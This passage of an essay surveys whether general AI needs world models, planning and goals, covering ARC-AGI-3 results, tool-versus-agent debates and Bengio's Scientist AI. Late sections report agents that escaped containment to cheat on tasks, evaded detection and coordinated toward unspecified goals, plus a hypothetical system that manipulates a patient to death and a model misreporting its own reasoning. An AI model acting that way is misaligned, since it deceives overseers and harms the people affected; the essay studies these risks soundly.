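Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the result. If the ramp and the lift were equally risky, either choice would be optimal whether boxes fell once in a hundred trips or nine times in ten, so we could learn nothing about the risk from the robot's choice. The ten-box test works because the robot has to compare the risk with a number.

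This exception probably doesn't help anyone who hopes to build AGI without a world model. Most human work takes more than one step, and a system that could handle only the next step would not be general.

### What the theorem leaves open

Few real agents are competent at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that no fixed δ can hold at every depth for a deterministic agent that acts only on the current state, unless the agent is optimal. An agent that does 95% as well as the best one on a single subgoal does only about 8% as well on a sequence of 50 independent ones, because small shortfalls multiply.

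Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. An agent may model a crucial step accurately, such as logging in to a website, but be wrong about things that don't matter to its tasks. However, their procedure certifies a transition by checking the result against the true probability, which the tester must already know.

Richens and colleagues found that their method can work even when an agent breaks the assumption. In random environments with 20 states, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, yet the average error still fell to about 0.03 for the agents with the most training. However, they had built these agents to plan with explicit world models. The experiment shows that a tester can recover an existing model, but it isn't independent evidence that agents acquire one when nobody builds it in.

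Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot fully see their surroundings. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the agent has unlimited time, it can do as well as possible on the test goals by choosing the right first action and then wandering at random. It has to know the probabilities and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to work out a route. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

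The theorem therefore concerns the information in an agent's policy rather than the process that produces its actions. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A version of Block's lookup table that covered every goal would pass the button test even though nothing inside it makes predictions.

A system can also use a world model without searching it. The depot robot could look up the probability of a fall, p, and take the lift whenever p exceeds 0.06. With the original scores, this rule always picks the same route as the full calculation, because the ramp scores 10 − 30p and the lift scores 8.2. But the robot doesn't compare outcomes, so like the robot with the installed rule, it would not adapt if the queue for the lift disappeared.

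### Rhymes that a model chose in advance

Researchers therefore have to look inside a system to find out whether it plans. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it finish the couplet. A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and Anthropic says the team had guessed that this model wrote without much planning.

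An analysis in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the inner workings of its models, suggested instead that the model plans its rhymes in advance. Patterns of activity that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the injected word. The model often changed the rest of the line to make the ending fit.

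This is good evidence that the model selected a target and worked towards it, but it is less clear whether the model compared outcomes. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted a whole line for each and chose the better one.

The evidence from smaller open models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of implicit planning in 23 of them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. It found that activity at the line break carries information about the coming rhyme, especially in larger models.

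In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They argue that being able to read a future word from a model does not prove that it plans, because a probe could also predict what comes next in a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model needs no plan.

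In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". It has to choose "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen-3 models they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made it do worse, and boosting the same kind of representation in weaker models made them do much better. On couplets, even the large models often found a rhyme but seldom planned far ahead.

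In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network in the chess engine Leela looks ahead internally, even with the external search switched off. It represents moves later in a winning sequence and uses them to choose its first move. A trained policy is therefore less distinct from search than the tournament table suggests.

Leela's network can find a good continuation without playing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the network ranked highest after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but a later layer replaced it, usually with a quieter move. Most of the replaced moves belonged to sequences that sacrificed a piece. When the researchers weakened the late layers' bias toward safe play, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A test based only on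 the network's moves would have missed most of this look-ahead.

### From stacking blocks to writing plans

Early language models did badly on tests that required an explicit plan. In Blocksworld, a classic AI puzzle, a hand that holds one block at a time must rearrange several stacks. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used such problems in its 2022 benchmark PlanBench, and GPT-4 later solved about a third of them. When the group replaced the action names with unrelated words, such as "feast" for "unstack", GPT-4 solved almost none. A search program would have done equally well on both versions, because the rules were the same.

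The group concluded that the models were recalling similar-looking plans instead of working out new ones. In September 2024, it tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but about 24% of problems that required at least 20 steps.

In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Renaming still hurt its performance, but less than that of earlier models. Several stronger models have come out since, so failures on puzzles like these are no longer a good argument that language models can't plan. However, Blocksworld supplies all its rules, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the system has to discover them.

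The large improvement came from models that write before they answer, which suggests that the writing partly serves as a search. Writing before answering has been less useful in chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reports that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which only continues the written record of a game, had already played at a rating of about 1,700.

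A model's account of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum while separately working out its last digit. When they asked it how, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It gave that explanation after answering, and reasoning that a model writes before it answers may influence the answer more. But a sensible written plan is not enough to show that the model followed it.

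### LeCun's case for planning

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines will not reach human-level intelligence unless they plan using a learned world model. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes how a machine could do this. One module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The machine adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost is low, carries out the first step or two, and plans again. The world model predicts an abstract summary of the future rather than every pixel, since details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable and usually irrelevant.

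He also argues that a planner can pursue a new goal as soon as someone changes the scores, whereas a reactive policy may need more training. In June 2025 his colleagues at Meta demonstrated this with V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mostly on internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

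LeCun also argues that language models are unreliable because they commit to one word at a time. If each word has an independent chance *e* of making the answer wrong beyond recovery, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, the probability is 37% for 1,000 words and about 0.005% for 10,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions look wrong for current models, as OpenAI's 2026 proofs suggest. A model can notice a mistake and go back, so its errors are not irretrievable. Richens and colleagues point out that errors in a planner's world model also compound, because each prediction in a long plan starts from the one before it.

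The theorem supports half of LeCun's position. To pursue many long goals, a system must somehow learn how its actions affect the world, and Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build world models explicitly, as LeCun proposes. But the theorem also applies to systems with no separate world model, so it undermines the claim that a language model can't have a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now use "world model" for many designs, including single models that predict future observations and actions together.

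LeCun's own design includes a way to act without planning. His machine can train a reactive policy on the results of its plans, much as a driver who at first has to think about steering learns to do it almost automatically. The chess networks show how well this can work. His claim is therefore most plausible for unfamiliar situations, where the machine has no earlier plans to learn from.

### Necessary in which sense?

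Only a few definitions of AGI require planning. One of these, the framework of Burnell and colleagues, tests only results, so a network that produced excellent plans without searching or comparing outcomes would meet its planning requirement.

Whether planning is necessary in practice depends on the kind of planning. Nobody has shown that a general system needs a separate world model and an explicit search through it. But given the theorem, it is hard to see how a system could be general without a lot of predictive knowledge, wherever it stores that knowledge. A general system probably also has to work out some consequences when it acts.

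The main reason for a general system to plan as it works is that planning everything beforehand takes so much computation. Ruoss and colleagues needed 8,864 days of engine time to prepare a network for chess, a single game whose rules never change, and the network still lost to programs that searched. A general system would face tasks that nobody had planned for, under rules that sometimes change. A trained policy can handle some of these tasks by analogy with old ones, but the less a task resembles those it was trained on, the more the system gains from checking what its possible actions would lead to.

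If a network could handle long, unfamiliar tasks as well as a person does, without looking ahead internally or writing out intermediate steps, it would show that a general system doesn't need to plan. The leading language models don't meet this condition, because they write out many intermediate steps when a problem is hard.

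## What did a benchmark that tests modelling, goal-setting and planning together show?

ARC-AGI-3, which François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts the player in a small video game without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities that the games test together. A game called ls20 illustrates them:

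- *Exploration* is acting in order to learn. The player presses an arrow key and sees which shape moves.
- *Modelling* is building a world model from the results. The player notices that stepping on a certain marker rotates the symbol it carries.
- *Goal-setting* is working out which state to aim for. Here, the carried symbol has to match one inside a box.
- *Planning and execution* is finding a way there and correcting it when something unexpected happens. The player has to touch the marker the right number of times and reach the box before its energy runs out.

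### Keeping the games unfamiliar

A system that had practised on similar games could win without much exploration or modelling. The designers therefore left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared the games. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, two games that each needed a 300-line program would fail this test if one 300-line program could solve both.

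Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, and it kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. The average tester did less well, scoring an estimated 48% on the public games according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

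### The scoring rule

The score rewards players for needing few actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the player took, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

In the foundation's example, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 100. The ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the system scores 1%. With 20 actions, it would score 25%. The limit of 1.15 stops one very fast level from distorting the total.

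The 1% example could not occur in an official run, because ARC Prize stops a system at five times the human number of actions to save money. The slowest possible win on this level therefore takes 50 actions and earns 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model loses no points for thinking longer between actions.

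### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. A model that clears only the first level of a six-level game, at human speed, scores 1/21, or 4.8%, so these models usually either failed the easy first level or cleared it very slowly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It found three recurring errors. The most common was noticing what an action did without turning it into a rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two to paint the target pattern.

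The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were the bat-and-ball arcade game Breakout. The models sometimes won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push things, and it never recovered from its mistake.

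Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. Stating a new concept was therefore of little use to GPT-5.5, because it didn't build a plan on it.

Scores then rose quickly. The figures below come from the foundation's reports, including ARC Prize's *Results*, and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results the foundation announced on December 4.

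| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in a run with the adapter. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, even on games that machines could finish.

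### Why the harness mattered so much

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its task. It determines what input the model receives on each turn, what information carries over from earlier turns and which tools the model can use.

ARC Prize's standard harness kept a model's written replies but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out each game afresh on every turn. When the company kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

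Some of what had looked like an inability to learn was therefore forgetting. Forgetting can't explain every error, though, because Opus's mistaken belief about clicking in ka59 persisted.

Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair but software built for the benchmark is not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports two scores, one with each harness. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use its maker's own memory features, and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

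The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A model in the standard harness loses its earlier reasoning and has to rely on its notes. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions too, and the standard score is a useful measure of how well a model chooses what to write down.

Another possible explanation for Astra's high scores is that it trained on the benchmark's puzzles or similar ones. Its training data runs to April 2026, a month after the benchmark's release, and the foundation believes that earlier models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in its older benchmarks. Its evidence was that Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told it.

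In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that such practice isn't necessary. They gave Claude Fable 5, whose training data ends in January, a harness in which the model writes its world model as a program. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan at the first wrong prediction. The model scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness. Zeng and colleagues could study those games while designing the harness, so this is weaker evidence than a test on private games. However, the same harness also let Astra win all 21 public games in a different benchmark of hidden rules.

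### Are Astra's notes new representations?

Astra invented a shorthand as it played. In a game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, it wrote "14+=(59,11)" to record that clicking the cell at (59,11) operated the control it called "14+". In the same game, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours.

In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one that modelled moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

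Astra already knew coordinates and plus signs, but the rules it used them to describe were probably new to it, since the designers had taken care to make the games unfamiliar. Its notes also added information that wasn't on the screen, such as a model of the patrols that predicted where a guard would be next. The program that checked predictions could show if the model was wrong. These tools do well on two criteria for a new representation, being new and changing what the system can predict.

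The rules carried over to later levels of the same game, which combine earlier mechanics in new ways. Reuse across games is harder to judge, because Astra built its tools separately for each game and ARC Prize doesn't report whether a tool from one game ever helped in another.

Astra's weights did not change, so a new copy without the notes would have to start again. But the notes can still count as representations if we treat the model and its files as one system.

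Notes can also stay useful for a long time. In a large maze game, Zeng and colleagues observed Astra work out that a player on ice slides until something stops it. Astra wrote the rule into its program. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the model's history at least 20 times, Astra used the rule to plan a 38-action route through an ice maze it had not seen before, and every step went as the program predicted.

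*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that also learned each game only through its context and files. It recorded the rules it had confirmed and the hypotheses it had ruled out, and it scored 75.56% with an open model on a single graphics processor. Learning a new game evidently doesn't require changing the model's weights. It is less clear that files would be enough for a skill that takes a person years to learn, since none of these games takes nearly that long.

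ARC Prize could read Astra's shorthand notes but not the reasoning that the adapter preserved, so the notes are only partial evidence of how Astra achieved its near-perfect scores. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, was delighted that Astra builds them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he adds that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is.

### Is the obstacle perception or planning?

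In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. A model may receive each frame as 4,096 numbers, which makes shapes hard to see. When Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 as raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. Given a picture, it finished in 12 to 24. When it also had a description of the layout and could run code, it needed 6, compared with a human baseline of about 10.

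These differences are large, but Banwait ran each version only once. In another test, on a harder level, Gemini failed with screenshots alone but won in 6 actions after reading a briefing on what the objects were and how the game worked. The briefing went well beyond helping with perception and gave Gemini most of a world model, so the result mainly shows that Gemini could plan once it knew the rules.

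Banwait also ran a complete system on all 25 public games, once with an automatic description of each frame and once without. It scored 63.5 with the description and 59.4 without, but cleared slightly fewer levels with it. The two runs differed in other ways, including their length, and Banwait calls the comparison only suggestive.

There is direct evidence that planning matters too. Zeng and colleagues removed parts of their harness and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

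| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past events | 62.3% |
| Without the planning tools | 59.2% |
| With notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

On one level of ls20, the version without planning tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 transitions recorded so far, so better perception would hardly have helped. But the model worked out its routes by hand and took 233 actions to win, compared with 65 for the complete system.

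Frieder's entry scored 75.56% in the contest and Banwait's scored 16.53%, although both used the same open model, the same kind of processor and the same time limit. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices rather than any single component. This explanation fits Zeng and colleagues' table better than the claim that perception governs everything. The disagreement is also partly about terms, because Banwait counts a wrong belief about what an object does as a failure of perception, while ARC Prize would call it a failure of modelling.

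### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

Astra was more efficient than the human baseline at nearly everything the benchmark measures. But ARC Prize expects an AGI to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do, and it declined to call Astra one. The games have a narrow format and deterministic rules, and each has a definite goal that the player can reach, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

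Determinism makes learning much easier. If an action always has the same effect in the same situation, a system can learn the effect from one try. The depot robot's boxes fall on one trip in five, so about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) it would make five trips without a fall and might conclude that the ramp was safe. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can learn such probabilities.

Efficiency also depends on whether one counts actions or money. Astra needed fewer actions than the human testers but cost far more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

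The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4 and plans to release it in early 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

### Inferring a goal and adopting one

Goal-setting is the easiest of the four abilities to misread. The prompt for official runs gives the model its overall goal, beginning, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model only has to find out what counts as winning in each game, although *ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that chooses what to aim for partly from its "own intrinsic drive".

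*Inferring* a goal in this sense is a kind of modelling. That ls20 ends when the two symbols match is a hypothesis, and reaching the next level confirms it. In one of Banwait's runs, the system restated its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it cleared. It was still trying to win as it revised its description of what would count as a win.

*Adopting* a goal would mean making it a final goal. A depot robot might watch the staff and infer that they want bottles to arrive unbroken. It would have adopted that goal only if it kept protecting the bottles even after nobody wanted the bottles. A model's subgoals, such as extending one of the coloured mechanisms, don't count as adopted goals either, because they are means to winning.

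One could test whether a model had adopted the goal of ls20 or only inferred it by waiting until it had worked out the game and then telling it to avoid winning. A model that had only inferred the goal should use the same knowledge to keep the symbols from matching, while one that had adopted it might resist the instruction or find ways around it. None of the published scores comes from a test like this.

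The human testers also had an external goal, because ARC Prize paid them for each game they solved. A few of them rushed, abandoning hard games to try more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions from its analysis because it thought they had misunderstood the payments, but they may have understood them and cared more about the money than the games. The scoring rule rewards only winning, so a player who worked out all the rules of ls20 and then spent the session making symmetrical patterns would score zero.

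## Can a system plan and judge outcomes without a goal of its own?

A planner needs some standard for ranking outcomes. Without its scores, the depot robot could still predict falls but couldn't choose a route. But the standard doesn't have to be the planner's own goal.

A dispatcher can supply it with the morning's parcel list. It can also last for a single task, as when a model playing ls20 tries to match two symbols until the level ends. Or it can concern only the accuracy of predictions. One example is the *Brier score*, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the difference between that number and the forecast. If a box has a 0.2 chance of falling and the robot forecasts a chance of q, its average penalty is

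0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.8 × q²

A forecast of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.16, the lowest possible, while a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.25. The penalties would be the same if the depot's owner wanted the boxes to break.

*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?* suggests, with low confidence, that learning to predict may produce more general knowledge than pursuing a practical goal. A system that learned only from how many paperclips it made might never form the concept of a dog, though this is speculative, since a paperclip factory might have a guard dog. GPT-3, an early language model, learned a good deal about dogs by predicting the next word in text, which shows that a system can learn a lot about the world without a practical goal.

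### Plans that the planner doesn't carry out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that general AI could work like Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that the Singularity Institute, which studied risks from advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*.

In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely results and the main alternatives. A depot tool would show scores of 8.2 for the lift and 4.0 for the ramp, and the staff could still choose the ramp if they knew that the lift was about to close for repairs.

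In *Tools versus agents*, a system asked to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure every disease. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person reading a tool's list of plans could reject it.

That protection works only if the person understands the plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, classed Karnofsky's tools as "planning Oracles" in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Such a system can plan as well as any agent, so its plans may be too complicated for the user to check. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong also pointed out that a summary of a plan might leave out the one drawback that matters.

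The summary itself could be dangerous. An exchange in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* describes a system that has to eliminate a patient's disease. It predicts how he would react to different reports and picks one so frightening that it leads to his death, which eliminates the disease. One commenter replied that this system is an agent, because a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it. That seems right, so a tool's designers have to make sure that nothing in the system scores the wording by what the reader does next.

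*Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem, which is that a tool might recommend that its user turn it into an agent, even if it has no desire to become one. The user can still refuse but will have a reason to accept, because the best plan for a difficult goal will use the best available resources, and one of these is the AI itself.

### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. First, waiting for human approval limits speed. If approval takes half the time needed for each decision, even an instant planner can only double the speed of the whole process. Second, the human may stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

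The 2026 market largely supports this. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them. But human review is still worth paying for in some work. In Epoch's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company that removed the human reviewer would work faster but produce worse results.

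Gwern's second reason is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to compute is an action. A system learns faster if it can decide which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

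ARC-AGI-3 supports the claim about learning. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, so a system that couldn't choose which key to press would learn much less. But the system could recommend a key, wait for a person to press it, and study the result. This would be very slow, but it would use the same intelligence. Gwern's argument shows that a capable system must make choices as it learns, but not that it must carry them out itself or care about anything beyond the question it is working on.

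OpenAI's work on the Unique Games Conjecture also fits this distinction. The model had to choose which ideas to pursue over hours of computing, but the standard for success was a valid proof. The model didn't need a preference about how anyone would use the proof.

The agents of 2026 have also not reliably learned when to stop acting. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. An ideal agent may always match a tool, but users must choose among existing systems.

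### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed another alternative to a single agent with a single goal, in which general capability comes from a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task. In a depot, one service might recognise boxes, another predict falls and a third propose routes. When a new kind of parcel arrived, a service that develops other services would build one to handle it. The collection could learn to do almost anything, though no part of it would have a goal for the depot as a whole.

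Current systems match only half of this description. One model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can play games, check proofs and plan research, so its generality doesn't come from a collection of specialists. But people often give such models bounded tasks. For example, OpenAI's model worked on each of about 4,000 mathematical problems for a few hours and then stopped.

The cheating agents show that limiting a system's assignment doesn't necessarily limit what it does to complete it. Bengio also describes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Drexler's services could therefore produce goal-directed behaviour when combined, even if no single service had been built for it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as assuming that concerns about agents are important, and adds that anyone who can build safe tools can probably use the same methods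 to build dangerous agents.

### How Scientist AI would work

The most detailed current proposal for a general system without a goal is *Scientist AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They say agency requires three things, each a matter of degree: intelligence, ways to act on the world, and *goal-directedness*, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Scientist AI is meant to have a lot of intelligence, very limited ways to act and no goals.

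The system's training starts with a change to the data. Ordinary text contains false claims and reflects its writers' aims, and a model that imitates the text may pick up both. The designers therefore attach a source to each claim. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making them without having to believe the claims.

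A *world model* then generates theories about what caused the data. Each theory's weight depends on how simple it is and how well it predicts the data. As in Solomonoff's learner, every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight.

Suppose the system is comparing two theories about the depot. The first is that every box has a 2% chance of falling on the ramp. The second is that boxes whose weight swings have a 20% chance and the rest never fall. The second theory takes ten more bits to state, so it starts out 1/1,024 as probable as the first. In a batch of 100 boxes, ten have weight that swings, and the only boxes that fall are two of those ten. This result is about 121 times as likely under the second theory, but the first is still about 8 times as probable. After another batch with the same result, the second is about 14 times as probable as the first.

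An *inference machine* uses these weights to answer questions. When asked how likely a swinging box is to fall, it averages the two theories' predictions and answers about 4% after the first batch and 19% after the second. A real system could not list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average, partly from examples generated by the world model.

The last part of the design is meant to keep the system from acquiring preferences about outcomes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that companies train current assistants to please users, which teaches them to "care" about the effects of their answers. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset, and its training would never reward an answer for the effects of its use. Engineers would not be allowed to choose a version because it proved more accurate in use, but they could add new observations to the dataset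 for a later training run.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this *consequence-invariant* training and illustrate the mathematical version with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The system's forecasts influence the direction. The setting is symmetrical around zero, so a consequence-invariant system must treat mirror-image positions alike. If it pushes the number right from 3, it must push it left from −3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from both positions, which would require pushing it right each time. The condition rules out many preferences but not all of them, since the system could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image.

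### What LawZero has achieved in 2026

To build the system, Bengio founded the Montreal organisation LawZero in June 2025. Philanthropists provided $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's main theoretical advance is the formal safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026. It states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The *predictor* is the part of Scientist AI that gives probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

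The inequality is almost true by definition, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the disasters they consider would require many coordinated errors about safety. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards such errors. They also suggest testing whether information available to the training process, such as the size of its updates, reveals which predictors are dangerous among those with equal training scores. If it does, training might be favouring the dangerous ones.

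*AI and World Models* (2026) objected in January that nobody has a tractable theory of what a neural network does, so nobody can prove general results about a world model made from one. The July argument avoids part of this objection because it covers the whole range of predictors that training might produce. But it relies on assumptions about how training behaves, which a critic could also reasonably doubt. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might contain beliefs it can't express in words, and that a hidden goal would be hard to detect among them.

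The system is still under construction. For example, the July paper specifies what relabelling the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe tests of the separate components at increasing scales.

### Does inquiry need a goal?

A standard of accuracy can rank answers, but it can't determine which questions are worth asking. The depot contains countless facts that a system could learn, such as the number of scratches on each conveyor belt. The system needs some other standard to choose to study falling boxes instead.

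The 2025 proposal uses *information gain*, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose the two theories about falls are now equally likely, so one bit of information would settle the question. The theory about swinging boxes also implies that all these boxes contain liquid, while the rival theory implies that half of them do.

| Experiment | Average information gain | Average number of broken boxes |
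|---|---|---|
| Send one swinging box up the ramp | 0.07 bits | 0.11 |
| Open one swinging box | 0.31 bits | 0 |
| Send ten swinging boxes up the ramp | 0.50 bits | 1.1 |

The experiment that breaks the most boxes ranks first if the only criterion is how much information each experiment would provide. A robot that carried out its own top choice would behave like an agent whose goal was to gain knowledge. Under the proposal, people therefore carry out the experiments, and a second copy of Scientist AI screens out dangerous ones.

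More recent versions of Scientist AI further separate the system from the search for knowledge. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the past data equally well, it averages them instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them. Bengio and colleagues put any search or use of tools in ordinary program code outside the predictor, where people can inspect the rules.

The objection is therefore right that inquiry as a whole needs something to select its questions. But a person or a short program can select them, and the selection can change with each project. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which scientists choose the experiments and AI links each result to the hypothesis behind it. Gwern's argument about speed has less force here, because an hour of human deliberation hardly delays an experiment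 that takes a month.

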